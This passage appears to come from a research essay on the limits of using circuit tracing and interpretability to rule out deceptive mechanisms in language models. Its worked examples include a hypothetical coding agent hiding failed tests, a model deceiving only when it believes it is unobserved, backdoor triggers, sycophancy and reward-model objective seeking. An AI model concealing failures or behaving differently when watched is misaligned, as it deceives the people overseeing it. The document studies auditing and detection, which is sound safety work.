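Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. They added that this was hard to quantify, and that even the successful cases revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate is a judgement about whether researchers learned something interesting, not a measure of how often graphs reveal a mechanism known to be there. The share of prompts could be higher or lower for deception.

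Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an updated success rate. The work on attention should have raised it, since it explained prompts on which the first graphs had failed, but Kamath and colleagues report only a few case studies, without a success rate. Success also depends heavily on the task. The results on the capital-city questions, for example, were nearly perfect.

Lindsey and colleagues' study of poems shows how hard it is to interpret a failure to find something. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Before the model began that line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The model ended the line with "rabbit", and changing these features changed the final word, so it had evidently planned the rhyme. The features were active only on the line break, so an investigator who looked only at the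 words of the second line would have missed them.

In a study of how a language model writes poems, researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Either the transcoder had no features for the planned words in the other half, or the model hadn't planned them, and the researchers couldn't tell which. The share of poems with detected planning is the share in which the model planned, multiplied by the share of those plans that the method detected. A result of 50% could mean that the model always planned and the method detected half of the plans, that the model planned half the time and the method detected every plan, or that the model planned 80% of the time and the method detected 62.5% of the plans. The graphs alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

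Hanna and Ameisen later ran a stronger test on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They replaced the features for the rhyme sound at the end of a poem's first line with features from another poem, which often changed the rhyme in the larger models. To test whether the models had also written the rest of the second line to prepare for the new rhyme, they removed its last word and steered the models towards the new rhyme again, once after the original words and once after the changed ones. The new rhyme appeared about equally often in both cases, so they concluded that the models did little planning of this kind.

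Their negative result is more convincing because it relies on what the models wrote as well as on the features the researchers happened to find. It is still incomplete, because their automatic search missed some of the rhyme features, and the largest model did seem to prepare for a particular word in a minority of couplets. It also doesn't settle the question about Haiku, which is a different model.

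### When removing a component changes nothing

An auditor may also try to rule out a mechanism by suppressing a suspicious group of features. If the agent still gives the same false report, that group seems not to have mattered, but this test is unreliable because backup heads can compensate for the suppressed features.

Suppose one head adds 2.0 to the logit for "passed", and the auditor counts the report as unchanged if "passed" leads "failed" by more than 1.0. Without a backup, removing the head would reduce the lead from 2.5 to 0.5. But if a backup head makes up 70% of the loss, the share that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, it adds 1.4 and the lead is still 1.9. The auditor then counts the report as unchanged and clears a head that supplied most of the original lead.

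Kamath and colleagues suspect they met this problem in the Aunt Sally example. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many interventions. They think later heads had been compensating, though they left a detailed study for future work.

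Other components may compensate when one is removed, which hides its effect. Auditors can reduce this problem by freezing the rest of the model during the removal, or by removing several suspected components together. They can also look at what the component added in the original run, before any backup responded. But they have to find the component before they can run these checks, and to remove several at once they have to guess which ones back each other up. Finding that a removal changed nothing is therefore good evidence only that the model can produce the answer without that component.

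### How far a clean graph should lower suspicion

All these omissions reduce the detection rate, which is the probability that an investigator would find a deceptive mechanism if one had contributed to the answer. Let p be the probability of such a mechanism before tracing and d the detection rate. If there are no false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

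Suppose an auditor has 1,000 suspicious answers, and a deceptive mechanism contributed to 100 of them, so p is 10%. With a detection rate of 25%, tracing catches 25 of the 100 and misses 75. The 900 honest answers also have clean graphs. Of the 975 answers with clean graphs, 75 are deceptive, so a clean graph lowers the probability of deception only from 10% to about 7.7%.

With a detection rate of 95%, tracing misses only 5 of the 100 cases with a deceptive mechanism. The probability that a mechanism is present after a clean result is then 5 in 905, or about 0.6%, which might well change a decision. Real detection rates for deceptive mechanisms are unknown. The 25% detection rate is only an illustration, borrowed from the estimate of how often tracing gives satisfying insight.

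A clean result is less informative if the method also raises false alarms. If it flagged 25% of honest answers and 25% of deceptive ones, a clean result would leave the probability of deception unchanged at 10%.

Repeating the trace doesn't necessarily help either. Two independent methods that each detected 25% of cases would together lower the probability to about 5.9% if neither found anything. But if an auditor traces the same answer twice with the same transcoder, a concept that has no feature the first time won't have one the second time, so the probability would stay at about 7.7%.

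### A limited claim that might hold

An auditor can best defend an absence claim by first narrowing it from "no deceptive mechanism acted on the prompt" to "no mechanism of a particular kind, above a certain strength, contributed to this answer". For the coding agent, that might be a mechanism that registers a failed test and suppresses any mention of it.

The auditor would first need to test the method on mechanisms of that kind. Researchers could train copies of the model to conceal failed tests, mix their false reports with honest mistakes, and give them to a team that doesn't know which is which. The team would have to use the same transcoder, pruning and labels as in the real audit. If it found the mechanism in 57 of 60 deceptive cases and raised no false alarms, the measured detection rate would be 95%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 86% to 99%.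 If the auditor initially thought there was a 10% chance that the mechanism was present, a clean result would lower that to between 0.1% and 1.5%.

That rate would apply to the suspicious answer only if its graph were about as complete as the graphs in the test. If far more of the influence came from error nodes, the team might have missed a mechanism in those nodes. The auditor could check by switching off the error nodes while holding attention fixed. If the model still gave the same answer by a similar margin, the readable features would be enough to produce it. That would make a decisive step in the error nodes less likely, though a backup mechanism could have compensated for its removal. The auditor would also have to explain why the important heads attended where they did, and compare the graph with one from an honest report to look for suppressed features.

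The reliability of a negative finding also depends on how likely it was that there was something to find. The pipeline for the capital-city questions detected about 97% of the middle steps that existed. Yet at least two of its three negative findings were wrong, because almost every question had a middle step. An auditor who already has strong reasons to suspect concealment should likewise be slow to accept a graph that shows none, even from a method that did well in testing.

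The hardest assumption to defend is that planted mechanisms resemble natural ones. Training a model to conceal failed tests may produce a strong, simple mechanism that is easy to trace, whereas a model that learned to conceal them during ordinary training might do it through many weaker steps. The measured detection rate would then be too high, and researchers couldn't tell by how much without confirmed natural cases to test.

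## From traced prompts to the whole model

Most safety claims cover untraced prompts as well as traced ones. Investigators who find a mechanism therefore want to know how many other prompts it explains, or, if they find nothing, how much that result rules out.

### Rewording the prompt

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also explains a model's answers on other versions. For the name-completion task IOI, one of their four tasks, they changed the order of the names, added a third person, made the sentence passive, or replaced the names with letters ("Person X"). For each of 32 variants across the four tasks, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit, keeping the top 5% of the model's edges. They then measured its faithfulness on 200 new prompts of the same variant and on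 prompts of related variants.

A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and scores can go above 1 or below 0. Scores also depend on how strongly the full model favours the right answer on the test prompts, so comparing one circuit's scores on two sets of prompts is misleading. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on giver-first sentences (those that name the giver before the recipient) scored 0.85 on such sentences and 0.55 on recipient-first sentences. But the circuit found on recipient-first sentences scored only 0.59 on them, so the giver-first circuit did almost as well there.

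In the table below, the bracketed number is the score of the circuit found on the tested variant itself. The two-person, active-voice and names rows use the same basic prompts, which mix both name orders.

| Circuit found on | Tested on | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient first | Giver first | 0.52 (0.85) | 0.86 (0.90) | 0.85 (0.99) |
| Giver first | Recipient first | 0.55 (0.59) | 0.95 (0.96) | 1.01 (0.85) |
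| Two people | Three people | 0.42 (0.56) | 0.63 (0.77) | 0.57 (0.98) |
| Three people | Two people | 0.68 (0.73) | 0.95 (0.93) | 0.98 (0.90) |
| Active voice | Passive voice | 0.55 (0.52) | 1.02 (1.06) | 0.90 (0.88) |
| Passive voice | Active voice | 0.71 (0.73) | 0.99 (0.93) | 0.92 (0.90) |
| Names | Letters | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.78 (0.92) |
| Letters | Names | 0.60 (0.73) | 0.66 (0.93) | 0.79 (0.90) |

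The passive voice made little difference overall, although GPT-2's passive circuit did badly on recipient-first sentences alone (0.35, against 0.59). Adding a person mattered much more. Llama got every two-person and three-person prompt right, yet its two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on three-person prompts. The three-person circuit worked well on two-person prompts, perhaps because it contains most of what the easier task needs. In all three models, circuits found on prompts with names scored lower on prompts with letters, and vice versa.

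Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants across all tasks and models. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall was larger than they would expect from the choice of test prompts. The circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in only one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7.

These totals make circuits look somewhat more fragile than they are. Some failures were tiny (in arithmetic, no shortfall exceeded about three points), and 101 of the pairs came from a single task, in which the model recalls which object is in which box. But that task also produced some of the largest failures. In Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the circuit found on last-box questions scored 0.93. An investigator who has worked out how a coding agent conceals a failed test in a short log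 would need to check long logs separately.

Two circuits can share many edges even when transfer between them fails. In the seven pairs that failed both ways, the edge overlap was between 0.30 and 0.48, compared with 0.58 for two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant and about 0.03 expected for random circuits. The investigator may therefore be able to show that part of a mechanism contributes to many kinds of prompt, even if no single circuit explains them all.

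### Two mechanisms in one circuit

Searching for one circuit on a wide mixture of prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the result can look like one general mechanism when it mostly combines separate circuits. Rai and colleagues ran a discovery method on prompts that were half additions and half box questions. The circuit it found in Llama scored 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the box questions, but it had largely combined the edges of the circuits found on each task alone. The circuit found on additions alone scored −0.17 on box questions, and the one found on box questions alone scored 0.12 on additions. With a cruder discovery method, the mixed circuit handled the additions but scored only 0.08 on the box questions.

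Averaging can also hide a mechanism that acts on few prompts. Most discovery methods score each edge on every prompt and rank the edges by average score. Suppose an edge adds 2.0 to a false answer on one prompt in 100 and nothing on the rest. Its average is 0.02, so it ranks below an edge that adds 0.05 on every prompt, and the search may drop it.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method scores every edge on each prompt, groups prompts with similar scores, and then finds a circuit for each group. When they mixed prompts from different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. The method also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed both ways, and in four of these pairs the new circuits clearly explained different variants. With random groups, the circuits did so in two of the seven pairs.

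For the remaining pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also gave it the number of groups to make within each task, which an auditor wouldn't know. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, which seems about right. Sorting can help an auditor avoid describing two mechanisms as one, but only for prompts she has already collected.

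### Rare triggers

Some mechanisms may be inactive on every prompt in an audit. Suppose the coding agent conceals failed tests only when the log mentions a release due that day, and a feature for this situation becomes active when its input exceeds 1.0. On an ordinary log the input might be 0.2, so the feature's activation and every edge from it are zero. Graphs normally leave such features out, and including this one would show only that it was inactive.

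Error nodes and pruning can hide a mechanism that acted on a prompt, but even a perfect graph would not show this one, because it didn't act. Activation patching wouldn't reveal it either if neither the clean nor the corrupted prompt contained the trigger. An investigator could switch the feature on artificially, but would first have to find it among millions of other inactive features.

### How many clean graphs are enough?

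An auditor can still use clean graphs to limit how often a mechanism acts. Suppose it acts on a fraction r of prompts, and tracing detects it with probability s whenever it acts. A randomly chosen prompt then produces a finding with probability r × s, and the probability that n independent prompts produce none is (1 − rs)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on r is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

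(1 − rs)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / (n × s)

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above the limit, an audit of this size would find the mechanism at least 95% of the time.

With 400 clean graphs and a detection rate of 25%, the limit is 3 / (400 × 0.25), or 3%. If the model answered a million prompts a day, the auditor couldn't rule out that the mechanism affected 30,000 of them. Perfect detection would lower the limit only to 0.75%.

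To show that a mechanism acts on no more than one prompt in a million, the auditor would need about 12 million clean graphs at the same detection rate, or 3 million with perfect detection. Nobody could read that many by hand, so the analysis would have to be automated.

The calculation also assumes that tracing has the same chance of detecting the mechanism each time the mechanism acts. If the transcoder has no feature for a crucial step, tracing more prompts may help no more than retracing the same one. Suppose tracing always detects a quarter of deceptive mechanisms and never detects the rest. The average detection rate is still 25%, but tracing more prompts won't detect any of the other three quarters.

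The prompts must also be independent of each other and representative of the use the claim covers. If the 400 prompts are minor variations on ten scenarios, they may give the auditor little more information than ten prompts would. With n = 10, the approximate limit is 120%, which is above 100% and therefore rules nothing out.

If a behavior's trigger is chosen to avoid tests, the test prompts aren't representative of real use. Suppose a model deceives people only when it is confident that it isn't being tested, and it does so in 10% of real conversations but in none of the auditor's test prompts. The auditor would then find no sign of deception in 400 graphs or in 12 billion. The resulting bound would be correct for the test prompts, but it wouldn't limit how often the model deceives people in real use.

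Auditors could partly solve this by tracing a random sample of recorded conversations. A transformer's activations depend on the text it receives, so replaying the same text reproduces essentially the same computation, and the model can't detect the audit. But the records wouldn't contain a trigger that hasn't occurred yet, such as a future date or a password that only an attacker knows.

### Reading connections from the weights

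Someone hoping to rule out deception could reasonably reply that a model's weights are the same for every prompt. If a feature for "release due today" can switch on a feature for concealing failures, that connection should be in the weights even when both features are inactive. An auditor who could read the connections directly could find it without a prompt that triggers it.

Transcoders make this possible in principle. Part of the weight between two features depends on the attention patterns, which change from prompt to prompt. The rest, called the virtual weight, is the same for every prompt and measures how closely what one feature writes matches what a later feature reads. Ameisen and colleagues used virtual weights to study addition and found, for example, that features for numbers ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they also saw features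 for many specific kinds of harm feeding into features for harmful requests. But they found most connections hard to understand. Virtual weights leave out everything that passes through attention, and many virtual weights come from interference between features.

Interference is a side effect of superposition. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If a layer only has to copy each feature, each feature would ideally have a weight of 1 to its own copy and 0 to the other two. But the weight between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so the weights to the other two copies are −0.5. When only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the three copies receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The layer then sets negative values to zero, which gives the correct output of 1, 0 and 0.

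The −0.5 weights do no harm as long as only one feature is active at a time. But an auditor who read the weights would conclude that each feature strongly suppresses the other two.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, studies this problem in small artificial models. In one model, which packed 128 features into 16 dimensions, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights wouldn't separate them. The note gives two more principled definitions of interference, but both require checking every pair of features. Thirty million features form hundreds of trillions of pairs, and the researchers worry that they will eventually need billions of features.

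Olah and colleagues think ignoring interference is quite likely to be safe when the question is whether a model is aligned, but they aren't fully convinced, and they have low confidence in everything in the note. They also mention a hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong. If that is right, an auditor concerned about attackers couldn't ignore interference. Even if ignoring it is safe, the auditor has to identify it first.

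Turner, Wu and Batson (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026) found clear examples of interference in a real but very small one-layer language model. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promoted "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data. The researchers measured how much connections affected the model's output and whether removing them made its predictions better or worse. Removing the 70% with the least effect barely harmed the model. But the expanded description started with 331 million connections, compared with the model's 2.9 million parameters, and tens of millions still seemed useful. Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading a whole model's circuits.

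For large models, researchers need a filter that needs less compute. Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features are active together in a sample of text. This removed many of the confusing connections, but it can also remove important ones, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time.

The filter would also remove a connection that matters only when a rare trigger appears. If the sample doesn't contain the trigger, the two features are never active together, so the connection scores zero, as interference would. The measures Turner and colleagues used have the same weakness, because they also depend on what a connection does in a sample of text. A sample that included the trigger might reveal the connection, so access to the training data would help if someone had planted the trigger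 there. Otherwise, the auditor can't easily distinguish a dormant mechanism from noise, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku many connections went unused across millions of tokens.

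## Whether circuit analysis can cover a whole frontier model

An auditor searching a frontier model for dormant mechanisms would have to examine far more of it than anyone has so far. Training a good enough replacement model might cost too much, and reading the graphs might take experts too many hours. Even if both were done, thousands of explanations of single answers might not add up to an account of the whole model. More computing power would help with the training and perhaps the reading, but not necessarily with combining the explanations.

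### What a replacement model costs

Decoders take up most of the memory in a cross-layer transcoder, such as the one with 30 million features for the small Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature needs a separate decoder for every layer it writes to, so the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers, as Lindsey and colleagues explain in their joint report.

A hypothetical model with 40 layers and a residual stream of 4,000 numbers would typically have about 8 billion weights. If a transcoder spread 30 million features evenly over the layers, each feature would need 20.5 decoders on average, with 4,000 weights in each. The transcoder would then have about 2.5 trillion decoder weights, some 300 times as many weights as the model. With a billion features, Amodei's low guess at the number of concepts in a small model, it would have 82 trillion. Few features are active on any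 one token, so running the transcoder takes less computation than these figures suggest, but someone still has to train and store all the weights.

Researchers have found ways to train a transcoder of a given size with fewer resources or in less time. Storing the activations of a one-billion-parameter Llama model for a billion tokens of text takes over 130 terabytes, but Lindsey and colleagues suggest keeping only a small, constantly refilled sample. Separate transcoders for each layer need far fewer decoders than cross-layer ones, and on GPT-2 they did worse, but not dramatically. Choosing a better format for sparse matrices cut one operation from 8.35 seconds to 0.87. These methods don't show how large a transcoder a frontier model would need.

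The joint report is more useful as evidence that the method works outside Anthropic. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and other developers later added Qwen3-4B. By the time of the joint report, people had made over 7,000 graphs on the public website Neuronpedia. Many of the original findings held up, and there were also some new ones. For example, "Because the suspect changed the file" could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". Llama has features that favour one reading or the other, and changing those features changed how the model continued the sentence.

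Parts of the graphs were also uninterpretable, and error nodes often kept the researchers from tracing the important circuits. Lindsey and colleagues found the results from these small models less exciting than those from Haiku, and described extending the tools to larger models as ongoing work. The replication therefore provides little evidence about whether circuit analysis scales to larger models.

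*ADAG* traces the model's own neurons, so it does not need a transcoder. It repeats some of its Llama experiments on the larger Qwen3 32B, which shows that tracing can run on a model of that size but not that anyone has explained the model.

### Hours of work for each graph

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports that experts need hours of manual analysis to get a safety-relevant insight from one attribution graph. At a detection rate of 25%, an auditor would need 12 million clean graphs to bound a mechanism's frequency at one prompt in a million. If each graph took three hours, the analysis would take 36 million hours, or a year's work for about 20,000 people.

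Tan and colleagues built a system of AI agents to do this analysis instead. A user asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether irrelevant features are driving a prediction. The agents follow the edges of the graph to find an answer, and can use tools to turn features up or down. The researchers tested the system on three tasks related to safety:

- finding irrelevant features that a probe relies on;
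- uncovering what a model knows but has been trained not to say, as in the word game Taboo;
- getting past a model's safeguards by intervening on its internals.

On all three tasks, Circuit Oracle did about as well as, or better than, task-specific methods that don't use attribution graphs. This is a good sign for automation, but where the results were only comparable, the graph may have added little. The last two tasks also give the agents a definite target, while an auditor with no particular suspicion would have to ask a much vaguer question.

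Automation mainly increases speed. An agent works from the same graph as a person would, with the same error nodes and missing features, so it can't raise the detection rate by recovering what the graph leaves out. Automation might also create a lot of new work. If the agents wrongly flagged one honest answer in 1,000, 12 million graphs would produce 12,000 false alarms, and checking them at three hours each would take one person about 20 years.

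Text length is a separate problem. Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question whether attribution graphs can handle thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A coding agent's log can easily be that long, so an auditor may not be able to trace the incidents that worry her, even if an AI system can read the graphs quickly.

### When explanations don't add up

Even if automation produced an accurate graph for every prompt an auditor tried, she would still have to infer from those graphs what the model does on other prompts, which is difficult, as the example of addition shows.

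Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. A simplified version for last digits places the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart. The digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. So 6 + 9 ends in 5, and the same rule works for all 100 pairs of digits.

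Attribution graphs of addition don't seem to recover this rule. They show features for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues say transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because their training encourages them to preserve information but not its geometry. An auditor with 60 of the 100 entries couldn't use them to predict the other 40, but she could predict all 100 from the rule. In an audit for deception, the missing entries might cover the rare conditions she is looking for.

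Researchers at Goodfire found something similar when they traced GPT-2 on the Greater-Than task, using a prompt about a war that began in 1711. One feature was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11. Others promoted large numbers whatever the year was, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. These findings differed somewhat from those of an earlier study of the same behaviour. The narrow features probably result from how sparse transcoders are trained to represent a computation, so the model may be doing something more general.

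Lindsey and colleagues suggest merging graphs from many prompts or training replacement models that preserve geometric structure, but leave both to future work. Until one of these approaches succeeds, Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubt about building up an understanding of a model from small parts remains serious here, and producing graphs faster would not resolve it.

### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

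The largest expense in circuit analysis is training a transcoder, which researchers do because they believe neurons are too tangled to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay he presents as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers have misread the main evidence for this belief. If he is right, they could avoid that expense by studying the network's own neurons.

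The most famous evidence was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Another example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Superposition would require later neurons to recover the car feature from that combination, and Cammarata says none do.

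He also retrained InceptionV1 with a better architecture but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated concepts as the superposition account predicts. This is his strongest evidence, but it comes from image models.

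The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He explains most of the apparent mixing as neurons coming to detect things related to what they already detected. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

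In 2023, one researcher had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The tools and standards have also changed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, is enthusiastic about the work but points out that the often-quoted jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison.

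Cammarata says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Neel Nanda thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He doesn't think it changes the big picture significantly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, also did not accept its conclusions.

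Nanda's more important objection for an audit is that harmless parts can combine into something dangerous, which resembles Segerie's objection to lists of features. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, and a mechanism can involve many more than two neurons. Readable neurons would make each circuit easier to study, but auditors would still have to find out which combinations matter.

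Cammarata says his team found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and that a companion paper will give the details. If those results hold up, they would show that the units stay readable as models grow.

### Asking an AI system to read the weights

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which GPT-6 Astra worked directly on the weights of other networks. It could identify which game a small network played from the weights alone. It also repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that kept repeating its reasoning until it ran out of space. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, which raised its score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Inc. Russia reports that the successful session took about 20 hours and the gain came mainly from letting the model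 finish its answers, not from new mathematical knowledge.

Astra could run code and test the language model's behaviour, so it did not have to understand the model from its weights alone. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that ordinary gradient descent found another edit in nine minutes on one GPU. In that paper's tests, which allowed shorter answers, Astra's edit rarely stopped the repetition. Takehi and colleagues also tried something closer to an audit, in which Astra had to spot a sycophantic version of the tiny model Gemma 3 270M, one that flattered or agreed with users too readily. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that Astra failed all four times from the weights alone but succeeded on all three pairs of models with a tool for examining attention.

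The Alan Turing Institute's replication, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), tested auditing more directly. It confirmed that Astra could name the games, but found that Astra mostly relied on the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the board. A person can see the same layout in a simple heatmap. On new games the researchers designed, Astra recovered where things were but mostly missed how the game worked. For instance, it missed that the player in Whac-A-Mole has to hit the moles, and described stepping on them as enough.

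The researchers then gave Astra and a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, the weights of two language models or two adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour). Astra and Qwen each had to say which of the two was harmful, without being able to run any code.

| Harmful version | Astra correct | Qwen3.8-27B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 190-million-parameter model, poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
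| The same kind of model, poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Adapter with a lying or scamming persona | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 | Near chance |

The poisoned models wrote gibberish whenever they met a certain keyword. Astra never found the keyword or described the behaviour, even when it chose the right model every time. It noticed that some rare tokens showed signs of training in only one of the two models and took them for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. Seven correct choices out of ten isn't good evidence of any ability, since someone guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. Astra also knew in each test that one of the two models was harmful, which an auditor wouldn't know.

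*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested something closer to an absence claim. In some of its tasks, an agent must tell whether a model lacks a skill or has it but is blocked from using it. Three Claude models scored about 0.5 on these, roughly chance. The best result for reading weights was much higher, at 0.928, and several agents could write working networks for games, so establishing that a network can't do something is evidently much harder than working out what it does.

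Reading a network's weights also seems to get harder quickly as the network grows. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. The models Astra repaired in the MIT work were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. Goworek and colleagues suggest that AI systems could already speed up the repetitive parts of interpretability, but nobody has shown that such systems can find an unknown mechanism in a large model by reading its weights.

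### Training models with fewer connections

Some networks are easy to interpret. Goworek and colleagues gave two AI systems a game-playing network written by Astra and asked them to translate it into ordinary code without running it. Both of the resulting programs made the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. But Astra had designed the network around explicit rules, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Training usually produces networks that use nearly all their weights.

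OpenAI has tried to get some of this simplicity through training. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025) describes language models in which only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron connects to only a few channels in the residual stream, so different tasks tend to use separate circuits. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with comparable performance. The researchers also checked that the circuits were sufficient and necessary for the behaviours they studied.

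An auditor of a sparse model could follow a circuit down to single weights without a transcoder, so the graph would have no error nodes. This resembles the proposal to run only the part of a model that people understand, except that developers would build the understandable model from the start. However, t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* reports that OpenAI's Leo Gao put the sparse models' ability at no more than GPT-1's. The researchers found it difficult to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Showing that a sparse model is safe also wouldn't show anything about the more capable model a company sells.

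### Proving how a model performs

A mathematical proof could cover every input of a stated kind, including untested ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a model's mechanism to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. They studied one-layer, attention-only transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list.

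With 64 possible numbers and four places in the list, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them would prove its accuracy. If the model works by paying more attention to larger numbers, a proof could instead check how much more attention it pays to each number than to each smaller one, which involves only about 2,000 pairs, and work out how often that difference must lead to the right answer. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism. More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds on accuracy.

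The method is therefore an unusually strict test of an explanation. A vague or incomplete explanation gives a weak limit or none, because the proof has to assume the worst about everything left unexplained. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.0, and each layer has an unexplained part that could shift the lead by up to 0.5 in either direction. With two layers, the right answer is still guaranteed to lead by at least 2.0. With ten layers, the worst case is a shift of 5.0, so the proof fails, even though in practice most of the shifts might cancel. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unstructured errors as a key obstacle.

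*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) later extended the approach to an MLP, explaining how a small network adds numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. These models are tiny compared with even GPT-1, so nobody knows whether the method can scale.

Auditors would also have to state what they want to prove, and nobody has a definition of deception as clear as that of the largest number in a list. A proof of average accuracy also allows for exceptions. A model that is right on 99.9% of 16.8 million inputs would still be wrong on almost 17,000, which could include a rare trigger.

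## Whether circuit evidence finds hidden flaws better than simpler methods

Circuit analysis can be useful in an audit without covering the whole model, as long as it finds flaws that simpler methods miss. Researchers can test whether it does with planted-flaw models, which they train to have a known hidden flaw. In the strictest version, a blind auditing game, the auditors don't know what the flaw is or how the model acquired it. Few of these tests have included a circuit method. Most relied on single features, probes or the model's behaviour.

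### A model that tries to please its graders

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a study that had found biases in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate. They then trained it to satisfy some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It also began to satisfy biases that had appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general objective and not just the specific behaviours it was trained to produce.

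Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that the first three teams found the objective and the fourth did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tried to provoke revealing answers, and searched the training data. The internal evidence therefore came from single features, not circuits. The experiment also can't show how much that evidence helped, because the successful teams had the training data too.

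Anthropic researchers built attribution graphs for this kind of model, but they already knew the objective, the biases and the invented documents. They had also included those documents in the transcoder's training text, which made it more likely to have a feature for the biases. One feature was active almost exclusively on text about the invented study, but it was also active on all 100 short chat prompts they tried. When they removed the chat formatting from those prompts, it was active on only one.

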